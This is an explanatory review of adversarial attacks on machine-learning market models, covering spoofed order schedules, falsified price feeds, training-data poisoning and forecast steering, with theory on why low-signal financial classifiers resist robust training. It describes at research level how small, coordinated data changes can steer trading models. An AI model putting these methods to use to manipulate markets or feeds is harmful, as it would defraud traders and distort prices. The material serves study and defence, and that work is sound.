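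They computed schedules on a linear model and an MLP, then tried them on all three Ford models with unseen data. The table gives the share of windows that received the target label, counting only those that the model had classified correctly and that belonged to another class. (This is a stricter count than the targeted fooling rate, which includes windows that already had the target label.)

| Model attacked | Schedule computed on the linear model | Schedule computed on the MLP |
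|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| MLP | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.2% | 40.5% |

The orders came to about 1% of the shares in the book. In one comparison, an unrestricted schedule fooled an MLP on 157 of 341 windows with orders totaling 3.8% of the book. Adding a size penalty reduced the orders to 0.9% of the book, and the schedule still fooled the model on 123 windows.

The LSTMs lost only about 15 points on Ford and GE under the gradient attack, roughly half as much as the MLPs. But the Ford LSTM was the easiest model to fool with orders computed on a different model. Goldblum and colleagues take this as evidence of gradient masking.

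The schedules also follow a pattern that a person can understand. To make the model predict a fall, the attacker places sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. Sell orders are above the average price and so pull the SWA up, while buy orders pull it down. The series dips, recovers and ends high, and the model predicts that it will drop back. Goldblum and colleagues explain this as a model that has learned mean reversion, the tendency of prices to return to their average. (They also describe the pattern as faked downward momentum, which fits less well, since the last orders push the average up.)

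These transfer results are more relevant to a real attacker than the 29-point loss. They still somewhat overstate the attack's strength, because the same researchers trained every model on the same month of data with the same input and labels. A trading firm's model could instead take as input the 40 separate prices and volumes that *DeepLOB* uses, and nobody knows how well a schedule aimed at the SWA would transfer to it.

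### Falsifying a price feed

Nehemya and colleagues argue that placing orders is too slow a way to attack a trading model, because the order book can change completely before the attacker's orders arrive. In their experiment, the attacker instead alters the prices that the trader receives.

The researchers used one-minute records of S&P 500 shares from September 2017 to February 2018. They tested a plain neural network, a convolutional one and a recurrent one, each of which read 25 minutes of data and predicted whether the price would rise or fall over the next five. The perturbation was a fixed set of 25 adjustments, one for each minute's closing price, computed from 120 windows recorded on three days in early January. The researchers built it up step by step, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had done for images. However, they used a targeted form of the basic iterative method (BIM) that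 aimed each step at the label "up", and they limited the L2 norm of the total perturbation.

The resulting changes averaged about 0.02% of the share price, or roughly 27 cents on an $1,100 share and 4 cents on a $141 share. For shares in five large companies, the average targeted fooling rate was above 92%, while random changes of the same size shifted it by no more than 2%.

That figure starts from a high base because the models already predict "up" about half the time. A further test on fifteen stocks allows a better estimate. The perturbation changed between 40% and 44% of all predictions and raised the proportion of "up" predictions to between 90% and 94%. If all the changes were from "down" to "up", the attack converted between 79% and 88% of the "down" predictions, which is still a very high rate for one fixed set of adjustments.

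On IBM and Apple shares, a perturbation computed on one network also worked on the other two, with a fooling rate of 93% to 95%. Nehemya and colleagues think the perturbations transferred because all three networks shared the same preprocessing code. They argue that many inexperienced traders may use similar open-source programs, so one falsified feed could fool many of them at once. A firm with its own private code would be harder to attack.

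Nehemya and colleagues also tested the perturbation on six consecutive weeks of later data. The fooling rate was highest at the beginning and gradually declined, but the lowest rate came in the fifth week, 2 to 8 February 2018, when the market fell sharply several times. They suggest that a perturbation computed in calm conditions was less able to make a falling share look like a rising one. An attacker could recompute the perturbation every week or two, since 120 recent windows are enough.

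#### Were the models predicting anything?

The three networks predicted the direction correctly on 66% to 68% of the test windows, which is remarkably high for five-minute stock movements and is probably due to the choice of label. In the experiment's code notebook, also titled *Taking Over the Stock Market*, the label is "up" if the average price over the next five minutes is higher than the average over the previous five.

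Suppose the last five closing prices are $100, $101, $102, $103 and $104. Their average is $102. If the price stays at $104 for the next five minutes, the next average is $104 and the label is "up", even though someone who bought at $104 has gained nothing.

A model can therefore do well just by copying the latest trend. Take a random walk, in which nobody can predict the next move, and let each one-minute move have a variance of 1. Fit a line to the last five prices and compare its slope with the change from the last five-minute average to the next. Before the slope is divided by its usual constant, its variance is 26, the variance of the change in averages is 3.4, and their covariance is 5. The correlation is

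ρ = 5 / √(26 × 3.4) ≈ 0.53

If the moves are normally distributed, a rule that outputs "up" whenever the slope is positive is correct with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π ≈ 68%

The networks achieved about the same accuracy, and the slope was one of their inputs, so their accuracy is not evidence that they could forecast anything. The claim by Nehemya and colleagues that accuracy above 50% can support a profitable strategy does not hold for this label.

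The attack did control the networks' outputs, so the reported fooling rates are valid. But if the networks mostly copied the recent trend, the attacker only had to tilt that trend slightly, which is easy when it is nearly flat. The average adjustment of 0.02% was also about two-fifths of a typical one-minute move for a share whose daily moves have a standard deviation of 1%. A trading day has 390 minutes, so the standard deviation of that share's one-minute moves is about 1% / √390 ≈ 0.05%. How well a model that could actually predict prices would resist the same attack is an open question.

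### Attacks on daily prices

An attacker has hours rather than milliseconds to tamper with daily data, but a trader can also check closing prices much more easily. Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues attacked a convolutional network that takes the daily dollar changes in Google's share price over 30 days and outputs "buy" or "sell" for a date two weeks later (*Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*, 2022).

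The experiment used FGSM with a budget of up to $4.54 per day, the average daily price change. That is large enough to cancel an average day's rise or double it, and thirty such changes in the same direction would move the final price by $136. At the full budget, the network's loss rose from 4.95 to 18.72, and its accuracy and simulated trading profit dropped sharply. However, the network already performed poorly on unaltered data. If these losses are averages per window, a model that always gave both labels a probability of 50% would have scored 0.69, far better than 4.95.

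Gallagher and colleagues also tried changing only one day in each window. They tested a change of $10.42 (two standard deviations) on each day in turn and kept whichever did the most damage. The Matthews correlation coefficient fell by about half as much as it had under FGSM. This suggests that the network's decision depends heavily on a few days, so an attacker might not need to falsify the whole month.

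In their third experiment, Gallagher and colleagues poisoned the training data, which changes the model itself and so does not involve adversarial examples in the usual sense. They reversed the labels on the 10% of training windows that had been least profitable in simulated trading, then trained a new network. This network was only slightly less accurate than one trained on clean data, but it lost $915 in the simulation while the clean network made $2,748. Each network was trained only once, and training runs evidently varied a lot, because the clean network in this experiment had a loss of 2.65 rather than 4.95, which they attribute to retraining from new random weights. Some of the gap in profit could therefore be luck.

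#### Steering a forecast

Luszczynski attacked a forecasting model, N-HiTS, rather than a classifier. N-HiTS uses 100 days of a share's price to predict the next 20. Luszczynski trained it on 360 shares from the S&P 500 and tested it on 72 others, using prices from 2015 to 2025.

Most attacks on forecasters try to make the error as large as possible, which may do the attacker little good. Luszczynski's attacker instead wants the forecast to point up or down. Let m be the slope of the forecast and t the desired direction, +1 for up and −1 for down. The attacker changes the input prices to minimise

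c · e^(−t·d·m)

where c and d are positive constants. The expression is large when the slope goes the wrong way and shrinks as it turns the right way. One version of the attack measures the slope between the first and last points of the forecast, and another uses the line that best fits all the points.

The attacker could change each day's price by up to 2% of the share's median price. The first version doubled the average slope between the endpoints, from 0.034 to 0.068, or lowered it to almost exactly zero when aiming for a fall. The line-fitting version raised the slope of the fitted line from 0.022 to 0.050, or turned it slightly negative. With a limit of 0.5%, the two versions still increased their slopes by about 30% and 34%.

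The endpoint version barely changed the average forecast error, which rose from 2.15 to 2.26 when the attacker steered the forecast upwards. The line-fitting version increased it more, to 2.49 when steering upwards and 2.71 downwards. BIM increased it to 3.38 but left the slope nearly unchanged. A trader who monitored only error size could easily miss the endpoint attack. However, the attacker had full access to the model, saw 300 days of prices at once, and could make daily changes up to a hundred times the average change in Nehemya and colleagues' feed attack. Luszczynski tested only this one kind of model and acknowledges this limitation. The result is also weak evidence about classifiers, because a steeper forecast changes the trade only if it crosses the trader's threshold.

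### How realistic are these attacks?

Timing is a much harder problem for an attacker than not knowing the future label, which is the easiest to solve because a targeted attack does not need the label.

Both universal attacks work on separate windows, with each adjustment or order in its planned position. A live model predicts again a moment later, when all the data have moved back one place. In the feed attack, the adjustment meant for the latest minute is then where the previous minute's adjustment should be. An attacker who alters data as they arrive cannot correct this unless the trader's program downloads the full 25 minutes again for every prediction. The attacker may therefore control one prediction completely but only partly control the next few, which the published fooling rates do not cover.

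An attacker who places orders also faces delay. In the simulation by Goldblum and colleagues, an order appears in exactly the snapshot the attacker chose, but a real order takes time to reach the exchange. A schedule of orders computed in advance saves calculation time, and it remains usable when the market moves because its prices are relative to the current best price. Nobody has shown how much of its effect remains if the orders arrive a few hundredths of a second late.

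*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack under conditions closer to live ones, though its targets are models that forecast household electricity use. The attacker sees only recent data as they arrive and decides at each time step whether to alter them. It altered fewer than 10% of the time steps and increased the forecasting error by a factor of up to 2.42, measured only on the altered steps. The attacker still had white-box access to the model, and a household's electricity use doesn't react to a falsified reading.

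The biggest gap in the evidence is how markets would react to an attack. In replayed history, the other traders do exactly what they did on the day, no matter what orders the attacker adds. In a real market, some might follow the false signal, which is how spoofing makes money, and others might trade against it. Gallagher and colleagues mention that other investors could push a manipulated price back.

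The market's reaction to a false order could make a fooled model's prediction correct. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) uses a neural network to estimate how a hypothetical order would change the expected price move in cryptocurrency markets. It finds that an order can have a short-term effect without being at the best price. If the estimates are right, a model that predicts a fall after a large false sell order may be correct, because the order itself drives the price down. Goldblum and colleagues keep the original label in such cases and count the prediction as an error.

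Testing this would require a simulated market whose traders respond to the attacker. *Repurposing Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting for Scenario-Conditioned Market Impact Modeling* cites one such simulation, an agent-based model of spoofing in which each artificial trader follows its own rules. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the market impact that emerges in generative models of the order book, which produce artificial order flow. Neither Goldblum and colleagues nor Nehemya and colleagues ran their attacks in a market of this kind, so their results don't show whether reacting traders would weaken or strengthen the attacks.

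None of the four studies of attacks on market models documents a real case. Nehemya and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no attacks on high-frequency systems that use technical indicators (features computed from past prices and volumes). They do describe cruder incidents, in which criminals traded through hijacked accounts and, in 2013, a false report of an explosion at the White House briefly sent share prices down. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because errors are common in high-frequency data and a trader who found a price wrong by 0.02% would probably assume it was one of them.

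## Why does training on noisy data not make a classifier robust?

A classifier for market data is trained on very noisy examples, and a little more random noise hardly affects its predictions. An attack affects them far more because its changes all push the prediction in the same direction. Market returns also contain very little signal, so the attack has less to overcome.

### How faint is the signal?

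Researchers often measure the signal with the out-of-sample R², which compares a model's errors on new data with those of a simple benchmark:

R² = 1 − (model's squared errors) / (benchmark's squared errors)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, a model that only matches the benchmark has 0, and a worse one has a negative R². Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, forecast the monthly returns of US shares, and their best neural networks had an R² of about 0.4%. These were forecasters, but an R² can be converted into directional accuracy. If forecasts and returns are jointly normal and centred on zero, a forecast has the right sign with probability

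1/2 + arcsin(√R²)/π

which is about 52% for an R² of 0.004.

Newer methods have not made returns easy to predict. *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (Office of Financial Research, 2026) reports results for about a dozen forecasting methods that Jeremiah Bejarano and colleagues ran on the same 25 datasets. On the 12 datasets of returns, the median R² was −3.8% for classical statistical methods, −2.9% for deep learning and −2.5% for hybrids of the two. No family beat a forecast that repeats the historical average. The researchers conclude in *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets* that returns are still "near unforecastable". On another measure, based on absolute errors, deep learning had a slightly better median score than the historical average (0.726 against 0.746, where lower is better). Each method used only a series'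 own past values, so a model with more inputs might do better.

The same methods did well on basis spreads, the gaps between the prices of closely related instruments, such as a Treasury bond and its futures contract. The median R² was between 0.57 and 0.62, partly because funding pressures recur at the end of each quarter. By the formula above, an R² of 0.6 corresponds to correctly predicting whether the spread will be above or below its average about 78% of the time. The weak signal found in returns is therefore not common to all financial data.

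A weak signal can still be profitable. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) forecasts daily share returns in excess of the risk-free rate. Its benchmark model CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, predicted the direction of US returns correctly about 51% of the time, with an R² between −0.25% and −0.03%. A version of the foundation model Chronos trained only on financial data reached 51.36%. Yet a portfolio that bought the shares CatBoost ranked highest and sold short those it ranked lowest returned 42% to 47% a year before trading costs. A forecast can rank shares correctly and still have a low R² if it gets the size of the returns wrong, and a small advantage adds up over many shares. Trading costs can eliminate the profit, though. At 0.4%, the highest cost tested, every portfolio in the paper's cost tables had a negative Sharpe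 ratio (return relative to risk).

### Random changes cancel and chosen changes add up

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A window has 100 features, and the two labels, "up" and "down", are equally common. Each feature has a mean of +m before a rise and −m before a fall, plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. No single feature is much use when m is small, so the best classifier adds all 100 together and outputs "up" if the total is positive. With d features, its clean accuracy is

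Φ(m√d)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Setting m to 0.0126 gives a clean accuracy of 55%, which is generous for returns. Setting it to 0.3 gives 99.9%, closer to an easy image problem.

The table compares an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.1 to random changes that move each feature up or down by 0.1.

| | Weak signal (m = 0.0126) | Strong signal (m = 0.3) |
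|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 55.0% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy after random changes | 55.0% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy when the attacker knows the label | 19.1% | 97.7% |
| "Up" predictions when the attacker raises every feature | 83.9% | 51.1% |

Noise alone gives the total a standard deviation of 10. A hundred random changes of 0.1 typically move the total by only 1, because most of them cancel, but a hundred changes of 0.1 in the same direction move it by 10. The signal contributes 1.26 to the total in the weak model and 30 in the strong one, so an attack that moves the total by 10 outweighs the signal in the weak model but leaves two-thirds of it in the strong one. Goldblum and colleagues saw a similar contrast between random and adversarially chosen orders.

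The attacker in the third row knows which way the price will move, but the one in the fourth row does not and simply raises every feature by 0.1 in every window. This makes the weak model predict "up" 84% of the time. Accuracy falls only from 55% to 53%, because the attack also corrects many wrong predictions. A trader who monitored only accuracy might not notice that the attacker was choosing most of the trades.

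Training on extra noise doesn't help in this model. If the trader adds random noise to copies of every training window and retrains the classifier, every feature becomes noisier by the same amount. The features remain equally informative, so the best rule is still to add them up with equal weights, and the new classifier is identical to the old one. The decision boundary here is already as smooth as it can be, whereas added noise may smooth out some of the irregularities in a neural network's boundary.

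### The point at which no classifier can do better than chance

The attack lowers the classifier's accuracy to Φ((m − ε)√d). A general result in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) implies that no other classifier has higher robust accuracy in this model while ε is below m.

Once ε reaches m, the proof that every classifier fails takes two lines:

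1. Subtract m from every feature before a rise, and add m to every feature before a fall. Both kinds of window now have a mean of zero and the same noise, so they are statistically identical.
2. Any classifier must therefore output "up" equally often for both kinds, and it is right half the time.

In the weak model, this happens at a budget of 0.0126, about one-eightieth of the noise in a single feature. If the features were daily returns with a standard deviation of 1%, each change would be 0.0126 percentage points, or roughly 1.3 cents on a $100 share. The budget would be 0.0034 at the 51.36% accuracy of the finance-trained Chronos.

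An attacker with a larger budget can push the adding-up rule's accuracy below 50%, as in the table, but a model that always outputs "up" still has a robust accuracy of 50%. Against an attacker with a budget of 0.1, a model is most robust if it ignores the weak features.

Adding more features of the same kind doesn't raise the limit. With 10,000 independent features and the same m of 0.0126, clean accuracy would be 90%, but a budget of 0.0126 would still reduce every classifier to chance. An attack of 0.1 would make the adding-up rule wrong almost every time. Combining many weak features makes the classifier more accurate on clean data, but it also gives the attacker more inputs to change.

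### What the example leaves out

Some real features are more informative than others. If one feature held the weak model's entire signal, with a mean of ±0.126, clean accuracy would still be 55%, but an attack of 0.1 would lower it only to 51%. Dan and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio can't measure robustness. They replace it with an adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, which measures the signal left after the attacker has removed as much as the budget allows. A trading model that relies on a few strong features should therefore be harder to fool than an equally accurate one that pools many weak ones, at least against an L∞ attack.

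Market features are also not independent, and their dependence can help either the defender or the attacker. If every pair of features had a correlation of 0.1, much of the noise would remain after the features were added up, and a classifier would need an m of about 0.042 to reach 55%. The attacker's budget would have to be that large too. Dependence helps the attacker when the signal is a small gap between two prices that normally move together. Subtracting one price from the other removes the shared noise, so a tiny gap can be informative and a tiny change can reverse it.

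The two-line proof also relies on the labels differing only in their means. Suppose instead that windows before a rise have the same average return as other windows but calmer trading. Shifting every return by a fixed amount would leave that difference intact, so the attacker would have to alter each return according to its value. How large those changes must be depends on the pattern.

Finally, an attacker on a live feed may control only a few features. *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) analyses an attacker who can change a limited number of features, without a tight limit on the size of each change. The attacker can destroy the information in those features but not in the others. If ten of the weak model's hundred features became useless, a classifier that relied on the other ninety would still be right 54.8% of the time. It would have to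 ignore extreme values, because under the plain adding-up rule a single enormous false reading determines the label.

### Why robustness takes more data

So far we have assumed that the classifier has the right weights. A real classifier must estimate them from past windows, and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows that this takes more examples if the classifier must be robust than if it only has to be accurate on clean data. The paper studies a similar model with two Gaussian classes, in a setting where one labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. To withstand an L∞ attack of fixed size ε, the learner needs a number of examples that grows as ε²√d, up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of features. With 10,000 features, √d is 100. This lower bound holds for every learning algorithm.

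One reason is that the attacker can exploit the random error in each estimated weight. On clean data these errors partly cancel, but the attacker moves each feature according to the sign of its estimated weight, so the errors add to the damage.

In the weak model, the estimate of each feature's mean from n independent training windows has a standard error of 1/√n. That error is as large as the mean, 0.0126, when n is about 6,300, or 25 years of daily data. With 1,000 windows, the estimated classifier would typically be right only 52% of the time on clean data, and the budget needed to reduce its accuracy to 50% would fall from 0.0126 to about 0.006. A trader can't always collect more data, because many instruments have limited effective sample sizes, as Rahimikia and colleagues point out.

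Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap in images. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The network could correctly classify its whole training set even under attack, but it was right on only 47% of attacked test images.

Their lower bound needs only one fixed perturbation per class, and the attack on the illustrative model works the same way. Raising every feature by 0.1 requires no knowledge of the window, so it is a universal perturbation. It should also transfer to other models, since any accurate classifier of these windows has to give most features the same signs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, suggest that reliance on the same weak features may explain why attacks transfer. That would fit the universal attacks on order books and price feeds, which worked across several types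 of network.

Schmidt and colleagues also show that data are easier to defend when each feature can only be +1 or −1, because rounding each altered feature back to the nearer value lets a classifier become robust without the extra examples. This works well for handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly black or white. But returns cluster around zero, where a small change can reverse the sign. If the weak model counted only the signs of its features, its clean accuracy would be about 54%, and the attack of 0.1 would still cut it to about 24%.

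### When accuracy depends on weak features

More data would fix the errors in the weights, but it wouldn't move the limit at ε = m. Tsipras and colleagues show this conflict in a model with two kinds of feature. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and an attacker with a small budget can't reverse it. Many weak features each have a mean of ±η, but together they predict the label more than 99% of the time. An attacker with a budget of 2η can shift the mean of every weak feature from +η to −η, so that together they predict the wrong label.

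They prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ·p / (1 − p)

against this attack, where p is the reliability of the strong feature. With p at 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can be right at most 19% of the time under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can be right at most 76% of the time. The conflict remains even with unlimited data, because the most accurate classifier has to use the weak features.

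In that model, a robust classifier gives up only about four points of clean accuracy, because the strong feature alone lets it be right 95% of the time with or without the attack. A classifier that predicts returns has no such feature. If the weak features are all it has, giving them up lowers its clean accuracy from 55% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Robustness and clean accuracy don't always conflict. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on small samples of handwritten digits, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, and the advantage disappeared as they added data. They think adversarial training discourages the network from fitting chance patterns in a small sample. Financial samples are often small relative to the noise, so the theory doesn't rule out a similar benefit for market models.

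### Memorising the noise

The adding-up rule is fragile only because its signal is weak, since it has not overfitted anything. A large neural network can be even more fragile if it memorises its training set, including labels that reflect only chance. On images, this memorisation often does little harm to clean accuracy, which researchers call benign overfitting.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, prove that it can do a lot of harm under attack. Suppose the data fall into k equally common clusters, each with a single correct label, and somebody flips a share η of the training labels at random. With enough examples, every cluster will probably contain at least one flipped label. A classifier that fits the training set perfectly must output the wrong label at that point, so an attacker can move any window in the cluster to it. The distance is at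 most twice the cluster's radius. The number of training examples that makes this happen with probability 1 − q is

n ≥ (k/η) · ln(k/q)

With 1,000 clusters and a probability of 95%, the formula gives about 198,000 examples if 5% of the labels are wrong, but only 22,000 if 45% are. A market model with a best possible accuracy of 55% resembles the second case, since 45% of outcomes contradict even the best prediction. The comparison is loose because those outcomes are real price moves rather than labelling mistakes, and because windows of 4,000 order-book numbers might need an enormous number of clusters. The theorem shows how memorisation could hurt a trading model, but it doesn't estimate the damage.

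*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) extends the result, finding that fitting noise can make the error under attack grow very large even when the true relationship is itself robust. However, experiments in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) suggest that natural labelling mistakes do less harm than uniformly random ones. Labelling errors caused by chance price moves are probably closer to the random kind.

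Networks can avoid memorising noisy labels. In experiments by Sanyal and colleagues, adversarially trained networks did not fit some of the mislabelled images. They also failed to fit some unusual but correctly labelled images, which partly explains their lower clean accuracy. But removing the noisy labels was not enough to make a network robust. This theorem would not apply to a trading model that stops training early, but the limit at ε = m still would.

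### Is the conflict inevitable?

Image classifiers may not have to trade accuracy for robustness. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the L∞ distance between images with different labels in four standard datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest such pair of training images was 0.212 apart, while attacks are usually limited to changes of 0.031. In the other datasets, the gap was also at least three times the usual limit, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images.

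Yang and colleagues prove that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate even when an attacker can move every input by up to r. It assigns each input to the nearest class, and a move of r can't carry the input past the halfway point. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in image networks comes from current training methods. Sanyal and colleagues object that the model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* assumes data that no classifier could separate robustly. They consider this unrealistic for vision because people still recognise the objects in altered images.

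Both objections depend on a gap between the classes, and returns don't appear to have one. If rising and falling windows were at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier would exist, whereas the best models of daily returns are right about 51% of the time. Better inputs might separate the classes further, but if even the best possible classifier for a given set of inputs has low accuracy on clean data, the classes overlap.

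Measuring distances between market windows, as Yang and colleagues did for images, could hide this overlap. In the weak model, the probability that two windows with different labels are within 0.2 of each other in all 100 features is about 1 in 10⁹⁵. A sample of any realistic size would therefore look well separated for an attack of 0.1, although no classifier can beat chance against that attack. The windows are far apart because they are so noisy, and the distance between them has almost nothing to do with their labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements describe samples and don't guarantee perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution. For photographs, it is plausible to infer that the classes are also separated in the underlying distribution, because people can tell them apart.

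*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) proposes relying instead on features that cause the outcome and dropping those that merely correlate with it. Causal features should stay predictive when market conditions change. They offer less protection against a falsified data feed, because an attacker can alter the recorded value of a causal feature as easily as that of any other, and the model receives only the recorded value.

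## Which assumptions behind image defences fail on market data?

Image defences rely on six assumptions that can all fail on market data. They assume that the correct label survives the attack, that one perturbation budget suits every input, and that each input can change independently. They also assume that the training data resemble later data, that there is time for extra computation, and that robustness is easy to measure. If robustness is hard to measure, the other failures are hard to study, because a defence can destroy a trading model's small advantage without anyone being able to tell.

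### Does the correct label survive?

People can check that an altered photograph still shows a cat by looking at it. Researchers can also use this check to set the perturbation budget, raising ε until people start to hesitate over the label. The check fails on market data because the correct label of a market window is a later price, which nobody can confirm by looking at the window.

A false data feed usually doesn't change the later price, but it can still corrupt the label in a firm's records if the label compares future prices with an average of recent ones. Suppose the true recent average is $100.00, the falsified records show $100.02, and the price then averages $100.01. The correct label is "up", but a firm that computes labels from its own records will store "down" and later retrain on it.

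Real orders can move the price and so change the correct label. In *Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models*, Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues (2021) added tiny orders to recorded order books, placing them behind the best bid and ask so that the mid-price would not change and the labels would stay valid. This keeps the mid-price unchanged only at the moment of the order, but the label depends on later mid-prices, which a real order could still affect.

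Adversarial training trains a model to give an altered input its original label. That label is still correct if the attacker has only falsified the data feed. But if an added sell order pushes the price down, the model learns to ignore a useful warning, and it will also ignore identical orders from honest traders. An order-book classifier may therefore lose part of its signal, whereas an image classifier loses little by ignoring faint pixel changes.

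### How large is a "small" price change?

Whether the 0.02% change that Nehemya and colleagues made is small depends on the share's volatility. If a year has 252 trading days of 390 minutes, and price moves are independent and equally variable in every minute,

one-minute standard deviation = annual volatility / √(252 × 390) ≈ annual volatility / 313

| Annual volatility | One-minute standard deviation | 0.02% as a share of it |
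|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.032% | 63% |
| 20% | 0.064% | 31% |
| 60% | 0.191% | 10% |

The same falsified price is two-thirds of an ordinary minute's move in a very quiet share and a tenth of one in a very jumpy share. (The sum ignores overnight moves and the busy first minutes of the day, so the true shares will vary around these.)

A perturbation budget fixed at 0.02% is too large for calm markets, where it trains the model to disregard moves that may carry information, and too small for turbulent markets, where an attacker can hide much larger changes among the ordinary ones. The obvious fix is to scale the budget to recent volatility, but the attacker may also have altered the data used to estimate that volatility. For low-priced shares, the budget can also be smaller than the smallest price step. On a $9 share, 0.02% is 0.18 cents, and a change of that size would stand out in a feed that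 quotes whole cents.

The effect of a limit on perturbation size depends as much on how the input is represented as on the number chosen. Most order-book models take in a list of the best price levels that contain orders. A one-share order at an empty price near the top of the list moves every level behind it down a place and pushes the last one off the end. In an example by Wu and colleagues, four one-share orders changed a 20-number input by nearly 400 in the L1 norm. When the input instead recorded the volume at every price in a fixed range, including empty prices, the same orders changed it by 4.

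The test used ten days of data for five shares on the Helsinki exchange and filled the empty prices on both sides of the order book with minimum-size orders. The accuracy of the *DeepLOB* network fell from 77.3% to 51.4% (the paper's text gives 47.5%). A simpler recurrent network fell from 70.7% to 57.8% when its input was the usual list of price levels. It scored 77.5% both before and after the orders were added when its input was cumulative volumes over a fixed range of prices.

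A better description of the order book removed the weakness and improved clean accuracy, which defences rarely do. But Wu and colleagues did not test it against an optimised attack. They applied one fixed rule to every book, without using the model's gradients. An attacker who knew about the new input could place larger orders at better-chosen prices.

### Can each input change independently?

An attacker can brighten one pixel in an image without changing its neighbours, but market data must follow rules: a minute's highest price can't be below its lowest, the closing price must lie between them, and order sizes are whole numbers. If an attacker raises a closing price that was already the minute's high, they must raise the high too, or a simple check will catch the change.

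Indicators computed from the same prices also depend on one another. Of the 17 inputs to the networks that Nehemya and colleagues attacked, 15 were returns, trends and standard deviations computed from one window of prices. Five prices taken one minute apart with a trend of one cent per minute must have a standard deviation of at least 1.4 cents. An attack that changes the 15 numbers independently could produce a steep trend with a standard deviation near zero, a combination that no set of prices can have.

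The problem grows when researchers turn prices into pictures. One popular encoding, the Gramian angular field, rescales each price to a number x between 0 and 1, converts it to the angle φ = arccos(x), and fills a square grid with

Gᵢⱼ = cos(φᵢ + φⱼ)

A Gramian angular field turns a series of ten prices into an image of 100 pixels. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Convolutional Candlestick Learner* (2020) notes that the diagonal pixels determine the whole series, because each equals 2xᵢ² − 1, where xᵢ is the i-th price after rescaling. Someone who changes the 100 pixels freely will therefore almost certainly get an image that no ten prices could produce.

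*Explainable Deep Convolutional Candlestick Learner* (2020) alters only the diagonal of the matrix that encodes a price series, then converts it back to a series and encodes that again, so the altered matrix still corresponds to a series. Random changes of up to 20% to each diagonal entry, repeated for up to ten rounds before starting again, fooled the network on 40% to 88% of windows, depending on the pattern. The network recognised chart patterns in euro–dollar prices rather than predicting prices. Changes that large may sometimes have destroyed the pattern, in which case the new label was correct.

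Filtering out impossible inputs after an attack works much less well than keeping the inputs valid during it. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on fraud and credit records, which are tables rather than market series. In one loan dataset, the instalment has to match the loan's other terms. An ordinary attack followed by a filter produced an average of 3.7 valid records that fooled the model. With the same budget, an attack that corrected records to fit the rules as it ran, and changed only the fields an attacker could control, produced an average of 2,832.3.

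On a dataset of online payments, enforcing the rules also raised the number of valid attacks, but limiting the attacker to controllable fields suppressed them. The choice of procedure changed which type of model looked most robust. An attacker doesn't need to know the rules in advance, because *CaFA* (2025) extracts them from the data and then finds adversarial examples that satisfy them.

A trading firm that trains its model against every change within ε loses accuracy by defending against inputs that can't occur. If it tests the model with an ordinary attack and discards the impossible results, a fragile model can look safe.

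### Will tomorrow's data resemble the training data?

Image defences assume that data will look much the same next year as it does today, which is reasonable for photographs of cats. Market behaviour changes, and an attack's strength can change with it. Nehemya and colleagues found that their perturbation was least effective in a week of sharp falls. Defences are affected too, because a perturbation budget, noise level or alarm threshold tuned on quiet months may not suit volatile ones.

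In *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, Baviskar (2025) tried to measure how much market conditions affect a classifier's vulnerability to attack. He split consumer-credit data into calm and stressed periods by stock-market volatility, trained a separate classifier on each, and attacked both using PGD with a budget of 0.1. The attacks reduced AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, 1.97 times as much in stressed periods as in calm ones.

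This is weak evidence about trading. The data concern borrowers, and the clean AUROC was close to 1.0, which is suspiciously high for credit risk. Because each period had its own classifier, the difference could come from the training samples rather than the stress.

Drift also makes attacks harder to detect. When an image classifier's accuracy drops suddenly, its owner has good reason to suspect the inputs. Trading models lose accuracy all the time because the market changes, so a trader can infer very little about the cause from a drop alone. The trader also has to test the model's robustness again on fresh data after every retraining.

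### Is there time to compute?

Some image defences call the model many times for each prediction. Randomised smoothing, for example, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority vote. If one call takes a millisecond (a hypothetical but plausible figure), 1,000 calls in a row take a second. In that time, an order book in the *DeepLOB* data would typically change about five times. Ten calls would take a hundredth of a second and usually fit between two changes. But some market activity happens within milliseconds or less, and even a few extra calls would make a fast trader too slow to compete.

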